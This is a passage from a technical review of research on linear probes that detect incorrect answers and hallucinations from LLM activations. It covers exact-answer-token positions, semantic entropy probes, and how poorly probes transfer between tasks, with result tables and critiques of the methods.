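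In one example, a "turkey" in bowling is three consecutive strikes according to the source, but the model's response gives the number as four. Annotators marked the smallest stretch of text that would have to change, here the word "four". Three people labelled each response, and a token counted as an error if at least two marked it. These marked spans resemble exact answer tokens, except that a correct response has no marked spans.

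A linear probe then used each token's activation to predict whether that token was inside a marked span. A pooling probe instead used a learned weighted average of the activations at that token and all earlier tokens of the response. CH-Wang and colleagues scored both with F1, which combines the share of real errors that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are right, and gave partial credit for overlapping spans.

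| Detector of marked spans | Summaries (F1) | Conversation (F1) | Restaurants (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, tuned for F1 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Pooling probe, best layer | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Expert human | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

Adding the earlier tokens raised F1 by at most 0.02, so the activation at the token itself contained most of the information these probes could use. Of these studies, this one came closest to locating the signal within a response. But its probes labelled each token, and the experiment did not test which token best reveals that a response contains an error. CH-Wang and colleagues note that the signal could appear before the marked words, as the model approaches a mistake, or after them, as it processes what it has written.

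They also had LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters read the responses that the 13-billion-parameter model had written. Probes on these models detected errors about equally well, so the signal was not specific to the model that made the mistake. This is plausible when the evidence is in the prompt, but it may not hold for trivia questions, where the answer depends on what the particular model learned in training.

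Another experiment compared the model's own errors with errors researchers had introduced by editing, a contrast close to the one between answer correctness and statement truth. Probes trained on edited errors were worse at detecting the model's own errors than probes trained on the model's own errors. For whole responses, F1 was 0.66 instead of 0.75 for summaries, 0.83 instead of 0.94 for conversation, and 0.71 instead of 0.90 for restaurants. In the other direction, probes trained on the model's own errors scored 0.90 on edited errors for conversation and 0.94 for restaurants, but only 0.17 for summaries. The summary annotations followed different instructions in the two datasets, which may explain part of the low summary score.

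Transfer between tasks was also poor. A high F1 can be misleading, because a detector that flags every response scores well if most responses contain errors, as 70% of the conversational replies did. The table therefore includes the score for random guessing.

| Test task | Random guessing (F1) | Trained on the same task (F1) | Trained on another task (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.67 from conversation, 0.65 from restaurants |
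| Conversation | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.84 from summaries, 0.81 from restaurants |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.06 from summaries, 0.71 from conversation |

Probes trained on the other two tasks did nearly as well on summaries as a probe trained on summaries. On those other two tasks, probes trained on a different task did little or no better than guessing. The summary-trained probe's F1 of 0.06 on restaurant descriptions means that it missed more than nine in ten of the faulty ones. It may have ranked them badly, or its cut-off may have been far too high for the new task, and F1 alone is not enough to tell which. Training a probe on two tasks together and testing it on the third did not help much.

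CH-Wang and colleagues offered two explanations. Each probe may have learned peculiarities of its dataset, in which case training on many more tasks might reveal a common signal. Alternatively, there may be no common signal.

### Semantic entropy probes

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to improve transfer by changing the training label from whether an answer was correct to how much the model's answers to the same question disagreed in meaning, a measure of its uncertainty. They reasoned that correctness depends on facts outside the model, while uncertainty is a property of the model and should be easier to find in its activations.

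For each question, they sampled ten answers. They grouped two answers together if each implied the other according to a separate language model, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. If six of the ten are "Hartford", three are "New Haven" and one is "Boston", the entropy is 0.90, and ten different answers give 2.30. Kossen and colleagues chose an entropy threshold to divide the questions into high and low groups, then trained a linear probe to predict the group from a single response. The ten samples are needed only to make the training labels, which don't require knowing the correct answers.

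This label misses consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of zero. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found the opposite problem in code. Their larger models often wrote many different correct programs for one task, so variety was not a reliable sign of error. Semantic entropy would have this problem too if the grouping treated those programs as different in meaning.

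Kossen and colleagues compared probes at the end-of-question token with probes at the last response token before the end marker, which they call the second-last token. With short answers, probes at the second-last token predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Probes at the end-of-question token did only slightly worse. This is not surprising, since semantic entropy is a property of the question and doesn't depend on which answer the model gives.

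Some of the highest figures, those for the biomedical question set BioASQ, can be explained by the type of question. Many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no, which allows few different answers, and a probe can do well just by recognizing them. But another test suggested that the probes follow the model's uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although it had never trained on questions with passages.

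Kossen and colleagues mainly compared semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which are linear probes trained on right and wrong answers. Both kinds read the second-last token to detect wrong answers, and they did about equally well on the dataset they were trained on. The researchers then trained each probe on one of four question sets and tested it on the other three. The semantic entropy probes had the higher AUC, by 0.105 for Mistral 7B, 0.099 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.077 for LLaMA-2 7B with short answers. For larger models, including tests with longer answers, the advantage ranged from 0.022 to 0.079. Measuring semantic entropy directly worked even better, but it requires ten extra answers per question.

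One possible reason, and the experiment's starting hypothesis, is that uncertainty is easier to read than correctness. Another is that an accuracy probe learns which topics the model is bad at in one dataset, which doesn't help with the next. The results show that a different label can reduce the drop in performance between datasets, but the "new tasks" were all sets of factual questions. The experiment didn't test transfer from trivia to, for example, mathematics or the sentiment of a review.

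### Short answers and fixed positions

Probing at the end of the question or at the end of the response had seemed to make little difference. Kossen and colleagues found that accuracy probes performed similarly at the two positions when the answers were short. In preliminary experiments, Snyder and colleagues tried the final token and averages over all the generated tokens, but neither meaningfully improved on the first position.

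But short answers make this a weak test. Responses in Kossen and colleagues' short-answer experiments averaged about 15 characters. If a model replies only "Hartford", the last token before the end marker is also the last token of the exact answer, so a probe that reads the end of the response is already reading the answer. In a longer response such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", those two positions can be many tokens apart. Even the longer answers in that study were single sentences of about 100 characters.

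Orgad and colleagues point out that many earlier studies used example prompts to keep answers short or limited the model to a single token. Others averaged over the response or read its last token, regardless of where the answer appeared. CH-Wang and colleagues probed every token, but in text based on a source and with a separate label for each token. In October 2024, Orgad and colleagues became the first to check where in a free-form answer to a question a probe could best detect whether the answer was correct.

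## The exact-answer-token finding of October 2024

Orgad and colleagues tested Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruct version, further trained to follow instructions. They chose ten datasets to elicit different kinds of mistakes. Three test recall of facts: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts), and Movies, their own set of questions about who played which character. Two provide Wikipedia text with each question: HotpotQA again, and Natural Questions. Winogrande and Winobias test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, and Winobias is designed to catch reliance on gender stereotypes about professions. The other three tasks are solving arithmetic word problems (Math), judging whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI), and judging whether a film review is positive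 or negative (IMDB).

The models answered by greedy decoding, with at most a short instruction and no limit on the form of the response. The one exception was IMDB, where the prompt included a worked example because the models had ignored the permitted labels. Most datasets provided 10,000 questions for training the probes and 10,000 for testing them, but Math had only about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing.

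Orgad and colleagues labelled responses by checking whether the text contained the accepted answer. They reviewed this method by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. On Natural Questions it marked some correct answers as wrong, so they had an instruct model judge those responses instead. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) reports a similar check of a similar rule, which was right for over 95% of English responses and over 88% of those in other languages. Orgad and colleagues also left out refusals, since they are easy to classify as incorrect.

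They then trained a separate linear probe for each combination of layer and token position, from the end of the question to the last generated token. To compare positions, they used the layer that performed best on validation data at each position.

### Locating the exact answer

Orgad and colleagues' definition of exact answer tokens, those whose change would alter the answer's correctness, disregards anything the model generates afterwards. Without that condition, a response that began with "Boston" and later corrected itself to "Hartford" would be hard to classify. Taken literally, the definition still covers too much. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", replacing "Connecticut" with "Ohio" also makes the sentence false. But the researchers used the definition only to check the output of an automatic procedure, which works as follows:

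- If the task has a fixed set of possible answers, simple rules find the one the model gave.
- If the question is open-ended, the program searches the response for the accepted answer. If it finds it, that string is the exact answer.
- If it doesn't, Mistral-7b-Instruct reads the question and the response and copies out the short answer, or replies "NO ANSWER". It gets up to five attempts, and the string it returns must appear in the response.

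Orgad and colleagues dropped any question for which this produced no valid answer. They then probed the token before the answer, the answer's first and last tokens, and the token after it.

### How the signal changes along a response

In Mistral-7b-instruct, the probes already do well at the end of the question. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the activation there reflects the model's general ability to answer that question. The signal weakens as the model begins to write, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again near the end of the response, though not as high. Middle to later layers usually work best. The researchers found this pattern in nearly all their datasets and models.

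The table gives AUCs for both instruct models on three datasets, followed by three results from the base models that show how much the pattern varies.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Token before the last | Last generated token | Last exact answer token | Post-answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
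| Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct, Math | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Mistral-7b, TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7b, NLI | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama3-8b, HotpotQA with text | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

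On Math, moving the probe from the last generated token to the exact answer raises the AUC by 0.18 in Mistral-7b-instruct and 0.13 in Llama3-8b-instruct. On TriviaQA, the gain is 0.14 in Mistral-7b-instruct but only 0.02 in Llama3-8b-instruct. For the base version of Mistral-7b on NLI, the probe works best at the end of the question, before the model has generated anything.

The last exact answer token beats all three fixed positions (the end of the question and the last two tokens of the response) in 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. It ties with the best fixed position in two and loses to it in three, and all five exceptions involve base models. On average, the exact answer token leads the end of the question by about 0.11 and the best fixed position for each dataset by about 0.06. The headline examples show larger gains than is typical.

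The comparison between token positions is nearly uninformative in at least one case, base Mistral-7b on IMDB. The last exact answer token has the same AUC as the second-to-last generated token (0.95), and the post-answer token has the same AUC as the last generated token (0.85). The response was probably just a label and an end marker, so these would be the same tokens under different names.

### A small region around the end of the answer

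The last exact answer token outperformed the first one, as one would expect if the probe needs the whole answer. When Mistral-7b-instruct was asked 30 times who wrote *The Kill List*, its answers included "Frederick Forsyth", which is correct, and "Frederic J. Brown". These names may begin with the same token, in which case the activation there can't reflect which name the model went on to write.

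Detectors that use the model's output scores may work best at a different token. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) sets out to test whether the first token of an erroneous span has a stronger signal in those scores than later tokens do. A stronger signal at the first token would be compatible with Orgad and colleagues' result. The output scores reflect the model's uncertainty when it chooses between two names, and later tokens may be easy to predict once the first is fixed.

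The post-answer token did about as well as the last exact-answer token. On TriviaQA, Movies and Math, the two differed by at most 0.02 in all four models. On Winobias, the post-answer token was worse by 0.03 to 0.05. The peak therefore covers at least two tokens on most tasks. Marks and Tegmark had similarly found the truth value of supplied statements at both the last word and the full stop.

### Comparison with the model's output scores

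To find out whether the activations contain more information than the output, Orgad and colleagues compared the probes with detectors that need no access to activations. The simplest detectors take the mean, minimum or maximum logit over the tokens the model wrote. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. The researchers also tried P(True), a method in which they ask the model whether its answer is correct.

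These detectors can also use only the exact answer. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city" and gives "Hart" a probability of 0.4 and "iconic" a probability of 0.1. The minimum probability over the whole response is 0.1, which reflects only the many adjectives that could have followed "an". The minimum over the exact answer is 0.4, which is relevant to whether the answer is right.

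Each cell in the next table has two AUCs, the first for the whole response and the second for the exact answer. For the probe, the first AUC is for the last generated token.

| Detector | Mistral-7b-instruct, TriviaQA | Mistral-7b-instruct, Winobias | Mistral-7b-instruct, Math | Llama3-8b-instruct, TriviaQA | Llama3-8b-instruct, Winobias | Llama3-8b-instruct, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 0.60, 0.68 | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.51 | 0.66, 0.71 | 0.60, 0.55 | 0.75, 0.80 |
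| Minimum logit | 0.63, 0.75 | 0.59, 0.53 | 0.51, 0.71 | 0.74, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.75, 0.89 |
| P(True) | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.45, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.60 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.63 | 0.62, 0.59 |
| Linear probe | 0.71, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.92 | 0.74, 0.92 | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.95 |

Restricting the minimum logit to the exact answer helps considerably on trivia and arithmetic, so part of the benefit of finding the answer does not come from activations. The probe's largest advantage is on Winobias, where the output scores are barely informative. On TriviaQA with Llama3-8b-instruct, the probe beats the minimum logit by only 0.04.

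The probe does not always have the highest AUC. For base Mistral-7b on TriviaQA, the lowest probability among the exact answer tokens reaches an AUC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe at the last exact token. For the same model on NLI, the mean logit over the exact answer tokens reaches 0.93, but the mean probability over the same tokens reaches 0.02, which means it almost always ranks wrong answers above right ones. Orgad and colleagues do not explain this difference. The two scores may be separating the possible labels, with the model usually right when it gives one label and wrong when it gives another.

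These baselines are also weak by later standards. Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, trained detectors on the ten most probable tokens at each step of the response. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the best simple statistic of the output probabilities had an AUC of 0.55. A network trained on the sequence of probabilities reached 0.78, and one that was also given the tokens' identities reached 0.82. The models differ from those in the 2024 experiment, so these figures can't be compared directly with the probe's. But they mean that beating a mean or a minimum is not enough to show that the activations contain information missing from the full output distribution.

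### Probes for types of error

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether a model's activations reveal what kind of error it tends to make. They sampled 30 responses to each TriviaQA question and used those responses to sort the questions into five overlapping types. They then trained a separate probe to recognize each type from the activations of the single greedy response.

| Type | How the 30 answers look | AUC across the four models |
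|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals | 0.85 to 0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are correct | 0.81 to 0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| Two competing | A right and a wrong answer appear about equally often | 0.61 to 0.68 |
| Many answers | More than ten different answers | 0.84 to 0.90 |

The probes are good at recognizing when a model's answers vary across samples, but poor at recognizing when it consistently gives a wrong answer. For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral-7b-instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. An error detector that mostly picks up uncertainty will tend to miss such a case, as semantic entropy does, because the answers barely vary.

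Consistent errors were easier to recognize on Winobias, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.90. But with only two plausible answers, a model that doesn't consistently get a question right often consistently gets it wrong, so the probe can reuse the signal for correct answers with the sign reversed. In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the error-detection probe to choose among the 30 answers.

### Whether the location of the answer reveals the label

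On open-ended questions, Orgad and colleagues used a program to find most correct answers by searching for the accepted string, and a language model to pick out the wrong ones. They split the work this way to save computation. But the correctness label also depends on whether the response contains the accepted string, so the label can almost always be inferred from which method located the answer.

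This matters if the two methods mark different stretches of text. For one arithmetic question whose correct answer is "95", the extracted answers include "3 years before the 200th anniversary" and "203 years after it was built". The last exact answer token in these wrong answers is part of a word, "anniversary" or "built", rather than part of a number as in the correct answer. A probe could learn to flag "built" without using any information about arithmetic.

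A simple calculation gives an idea of how large the leak would have to be. Suppose that a quirk of the extraction perfectly identifies a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers, and that the probe ranks the remaining wrong answers against the correct ones with an AUC of $a$. The overall AUC is then

$$f + (1 - f)\,a$$

For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, the AUC is 0.76 at the best fixed position and 0.85 at the exact answer. If the true signal were no stronger at the exact answer, the quirk would have to reveal about 38% of the wrong answers ($0.09/0.24$) to produce this gain. On Math, where the AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.92, it would have to reveal about 69%. A leak that large seems unlikely, particularly on trivia, where most wrong answers are names, like the correct ones. A smaller leak could still account for part of the gain. If the quirk revealed 10% of the wrong trivia answers, an AUC of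 0.76 would rise to 0.78.

The gain also appears on tasks with a fixed set of answers. Rules locate both right and wrong answers in these tasks, so different treatment of the two can't explain the gain there. On NLI, Llama3-8b-instruct has an AUC of 0.91 at the last exact token and 0.79 at the best fixed position.

Fixed answers allow another shortcut, though, because a probe can score well just by recognizing the label. If a model answers "neutral" to 100 NLI questions and gets 40 right, and answers "entailment" to another 100 and gets 90 right, a probe that only recognizes the label, and scores "entailment" higher, has an AUC of 0.77. Recognizing the label is easy at the exact answer, where the model has just written it, and harder at the end of the question. The shortcut is less useful on open-ended questions, where answers vary more, but it may still help. Goldshtein and colleagues raised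 their average AUC from 0.72 to 0.79 on three sets of factual questions by adding token identities, which they represented as fixed random vectors containing no information about meaning.

The position of the answer within the response may also help predict whether it is correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong responses to the same question from a model that runs the same layers repeatedly. In 185 of 237 pairs, the wrong response stated its final answer earlier. Position alone thus gave an AUC of 0.78 for ranking the pairs, while a probe on the activations reached 0.71. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that the position of an object's name in an image caption detects invented objects about as well as established methods that use the model's internals. None of Orgad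 and colleagues' baselines uses position alone.

*Excess Separability* (2026) calls for a control that would address all these worries: the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two groups, which here would be the words of the exact answer, its length and its position. Only the probe's margin over that classifier would count. It would also help to have one model extract every answer, right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues showed that this is feasible in a test on 1,000 TriviaQA responses, where each of their four models extracted exact answers from 95% to 99% of its own output. They did not report how well a probe does at the tokens found this way. Anyone using such a detector in practice would need that figure, because they would have no accepted answer to search for.

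Other researchers have tried to avoid the extraction step. The method in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) uses one label for the whole response and learns which tokens to read. In training, it selects the tokens with the highest error scores in each response and pushes the scores from wrong responses above those from correct ones. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) instead probes mainly at the exact answer tokens, citing Orgad and colleagues' result.

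### Where the model computes correctness

Even if the peak is real, it shows only where a linear probe can best detect whether an answer is correct. The model may have done the relevant computation elsewhere.

The models used greedy decoding, so the prompt already determined whether the response would be correct. The AUC rises from 0.76 at the end of the question to 0.85 at the answer, even though the model receives no new evidence about the world in between. The later activation puts the information in a form that a linear probe can use, and may combine information from several places in the prompt.

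Several different mechanisms could produce this peak at "ford". The model might compare the finished answer with what it has stored about Connecticut and record the result at that token. While processing the question, it might instead estimate how reliable its answer will be, and attention might then copy that estimate forward. Or the activation might contain only the answer's identity and some features of the question, with no separate record of correctness, and the probe's weights might combine these into a useful score.

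The dip before the answer is equally ambiguous. Even when the AUC is low at "is", the model can still use information from the end of the question, because later tokens can attend to the earlier activations. A detector that reads all the tokens so far need not show such a dip. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B. Its AUC on MMLU-Pro, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, rose steadily by 4.9 points between reading the first 5% of the response and reading all of it.

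The model may also not use the information at the peak. By the time it has written "Hartford", it has chosen its answer, and the rest of the sentence may not depend on whether that answer was right. To find out whether correctness information reaches these tokens, and whether anything later depends on it, researchers have to change the activations, as experiments published in 2026 did.

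## Poor transfer between tasks and the case for skill-specific signals, 2024 and 2025

A probe trained on trivia questions has limited use as a general error detector if it fails on arithmetic. Transfer between tasks is also evidence about how models represent truth, because a probe that has found a single general truth signal on one task should work on others. Researchers who tested transfer in 2024 and 2025 reached opposite conclusions, partly because they probed different kinds of answers at different tokens and judged success differently.

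### Training on more than forty datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, made the strongest case for a single signal. A truthfulness hyperplane is the boundary, perpendicular to the truth direction, where a linear probe's classification switches from false to true. A universal hyperplane would separate right answers from wrong ones on every task.

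Many researchers had trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues started by reproducing the failure of such probes to transfer to other datasets. On LLaMA-2 7B Chat, a logistic-regression probe reached 82% accuracy on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave about 63% in both cases.

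They suspected that the training data was too narrow, so they assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task, including reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection, and Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on the other eight, which came from the remaining three tasks: short answers to factual questions, news summaries, and sentence completion.

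Liu and colleagues gave the model each question with a supplied answer. At the last token, the probe took the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, rather than a whole layer's activation. LLaMA-2 7B has 1,024 of these heads. For each training dataset, Liu and colleagues picked the heads (usually one or two) that best separated right from wrong answers, then joined the outputs of all the selected heads into one long vector. These probes beat probes on layer activations by at least three percentage points.

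The table shows accuracy for LLaMA-2 7B Chat. The last column is for a probe that was also trained on other examples from the test dataset.

| Test dataset | Asking the model | Probe, new task | Probe, also trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 56.8% | 63.9% | 67.3% |
| TriviaQA | 69.9% | 71.4% | 74.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 81.7% | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| XSum (summaries) | 67.0% | 64.0% | 90.2% |
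| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 66.0% | 80.7% | 95.9% |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 65.7% | 70.7% | 73.0% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 56.5% | 64.4% | 73.8% |
| CoPA (causes and effects) | 54.5% | 62.0% | 75.0% |
| Average | 64.8% | 69.2% | 79.1% |

These are logistic-regression probes. A mean-difference probe did slightly better on new tasks, averaging 70.5%. On Mistral-7B, the mean-difference probe reached 77.1%, almost 13 points above the better of two methods based on the model's output. On LLaMA-2 13B Chat, it beat asking the model by only about one point (73.9% against 72.7%).

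Accuracy on new tasks generally rose as Liu and colleagues added training tasks. The number of examples mattered much less, and ten per dataset worked about as well as 800. One would expect this if a shared signal exists and varied training tasks help a probe find it.

The experiment is limited evidence for a single signal. It supplied the answers, so it tests whether a probe can judge a given answer, not whether it can detect a model's own mistakes. Some of the "new" tasks were also similar to the training data, which included long-answer versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For those two datasets, the main change was in the form of the answer.

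The third limitation is that GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers for four of the eight test datasets, while the right ones came from the original data. A probe trained on such a dataset could learn to recognize GPT-4's style. This may partly explain why training on XSum raised accuracy on XSum from 64% to 90%. GPT-4 also wrote wrong answers for some of the training datasets, so probes could have used the same cue on new tasks. Style can't explain all the transfer, because SciQ and the sentence-completion datasets come with their own wrong options.

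Even taken at face value, 70% is far too low for a reliable detector, though well above guessing. Training the probes on the test dataset itself raised the average by ten points, so they could use a good deal of dataset-specific information.

### Transfer among ten tasks

Three months later, Orgad and colleagues came to the opposite view after testing transfer on answers that models had generated themselves. For each of their ten datasets, they found the layer and token where a probe trained on that dataset worked best. They then trained probes at that position on each of the other nine datasets and tested them on the original dataset. This gives 90 pairs of training and test datasets for each model.

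They scored each pair by

$$\max(\text{AUC},\ 1 - \text{AUC})$$

A probe with an AUC of 0.3, which tends to rank wrong answers above right ones, therefore gets a score of 0.7. This makes sense for testing whether the probe's direction contains any information about correctness in the new task. But it overstates how well the probe would detect errors, since nobody would know to reverse its output without labelled answers from that task.

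For Mistral-7b-instruct, most of the scores were above 0.5, which Orgad and colleagues initially read as some degree of transfer. But this measure counts an AUC of 0.45 as 0.55, so it can't go below 0.5, and even a direction unrelated to correctness in the new task will almost always score above 0.5. Scores slightly above 0.5 are therefore weak evidence of transfer.

Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the AUC of their best logit-based baseline, the minimum logit over the exact answer tokens. This baseline needs no training, so a transferred probe is useful only if it does better. For most pairs of tasks, the probes did little better than the baseline. The exceptions were mostly pairs that seemed to need the same ability. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which they group as common-sense reasoning.

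Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific signals instead of one universal signal, and that earlier researchers may have overstated how well probes generalize. They could not explain some patterns, such as why transfer between TriviaQA and Math was much better in one direction than in the other. The other three models gave broadly similar results, but the results differed enough that Orgad and colleagues suggest each model may encode truthfulness in its own way.

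How much a transferred probe can gain over the baseline depends on the test dataset. For each test dataset, the next table gives the baseline's AUC for Mistral-7b-instruct and the AUC of a probe trained on that dataset, at the last exact answer token.

| Test dataset | Minimum logit, exact answer | Probe trained on the same dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
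| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| NLI | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA with text | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions with text | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

On five of the ten datasets, even a probe trained on that same dataset beats the baseline by 0.10 or less, so a probe from another task could hold most of the same information and still show no gain. On Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, the baseline is close to guessing, so almost any transfer counts as a gain. This may partly explain why these three stand out as a group, but it can't explain the transfer among the factual datasets, where the baseline is much stronger.

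Datasets in the same group also share more than a skill. Winobias and Winogrande are both pronoun tasks, and answers in the factual datasets are often names, so a probe might transfer between such datasets because the answers look alike. Transfer between NLI and the pronoun tasks is better evidence for a shared skill, since their formats differ.

### Equal AUCs can hide different information

A more basic problem with the subtraction is that two detectors can have the same AUC and still use different information, because they can be wrong about different answers. Suppose a model gives four answers, and the logits and a transferred probe score them as follows.

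| Answer | Correct? | Logit score | Probe score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| B | Yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| C | No | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | No | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Each detector correctly ranks three of the four pairs of correct and wrong answers, so both have an AUC of 0.75. But the logits put B and C in the wrong order, while the probe does this with A and D. Adding the two scores gives a perfect ranking, so the probe must contain information that the logits lack.

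To rule this out, one would need to control for the logits. One way is to train a classifier on the logit score alone and another on both the logit score and the transferred probe's score, then compare the two on new answers. If the second were no better, the probe would add nothing to that logit score. Another way is to check whether the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones when their logit scores are nearly the same.

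Even if the probe and the logits did contain the same information, there could still be a universal internal signal. The model computes its logits from its activations. If the activations contained a general signal of how reliable the model's answers are, and this signal affected the output, it would also appear in the logits. Subtracting the logit baseline would then remove the signal that the experiment was meant to detect.

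The practical conclusion is better supported. If the minimum logit works as well as a probe trained on a different task, there is little reason to use that probe on its own. But each of these probes was trained on only one dataset, so the experiment doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that training on many tasks helps. Orgad and colleagues also suggest more varied training data as a possible improvement.

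They also did not examine the mechanisms they infer. They argue by analogy that because models solve different problems with different internal circuits, models may also encode correctness differently for different problems. The transfer scores are consistent with this, but a transfer test can only show which probes work on which tasks.

### Comparing the directions themselves

In 2025, Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' weights to investigate why transfer fails. They used seven datasets: Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA for general knowledge, SQuAD for questions about a passage, BioASQ for biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K for mathematics. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, Phi-4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and labelled each model's own answers as right or wrong.

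Transfer was again poor for most pairs of tasks but good among Natural Questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Probes for biology and mathematics differed from the probes for these three. Azizian and colleagues call the three factual recall tasks, but they also describe TriviaQA as a reading-comprehension set that comes with a text. If they gave the model that text, probes may transfer among the three because the datasets ask similar kinds of questions, not because they all require the model to recall facts.

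They measured how similar two probes' directions are by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{|w_A|\,|w_B|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if the two weight vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen, most pairs were below 0.5, while Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which transferred well, were above 0.7. The pattern was similar in the other models, with even lower values.

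Azizian and colleagues use "nearly orthogonal" loosely, for directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, whereas two random vectors with 3,584 numbers, the size of Qwen's activations, typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Probes can also have a cosine of exactly 0.5 when half of each weight vector's squared length comes from a part they all share. This happens if each vector is the sum of the shared part and a task-specific part, with all the parts equally long and at right angles to each other.

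Cosine similarity partly predicted transfer. Its correlation with how well a probe did on the other task, relative to a probe trained on that task, was 0.59, so it accounts for about a third of the variation ($0.59^2 \approx 0.35$). Azizian and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to the different directions, but a correlation can't establish that. How alike two datasets are in topic and format, for example, could affect both the directions and the transfer.

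Cosine similarity also doesn't account for how much the activations vary along each direction. A covariance-weighted measure from 2026 was designed to correct this.

They also trained sparse probes, replacing the usual penalty on large weights with one that pushes many weights to exactly zero. These worked as well as ordinary probes, and the researchers could check which of the 3,584 numbers each probe used. The overlap was under 15% for most pairs of tasks, but over 30% for the pairs that transferred well.

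Sparse probes can exaggerate the difference between tasks, so this evidence may be weaker than it looks. When several numbers in an activation contain much the same information, a sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. Two sparse probes could therefore use different numbers to read the same signal. The overlap between two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would be a useful comparison.

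### Training on all the other tasks

In the most direct test of transfer, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets together and tested it on a seventh. Whichever of the seven datasets they held out, the probe did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset.

One might object that the six datasets contained the right ingredients in the wrong proportions. To check this, they took the six separately trained weight vectors and searched for the best mixture of them for the seventh task:

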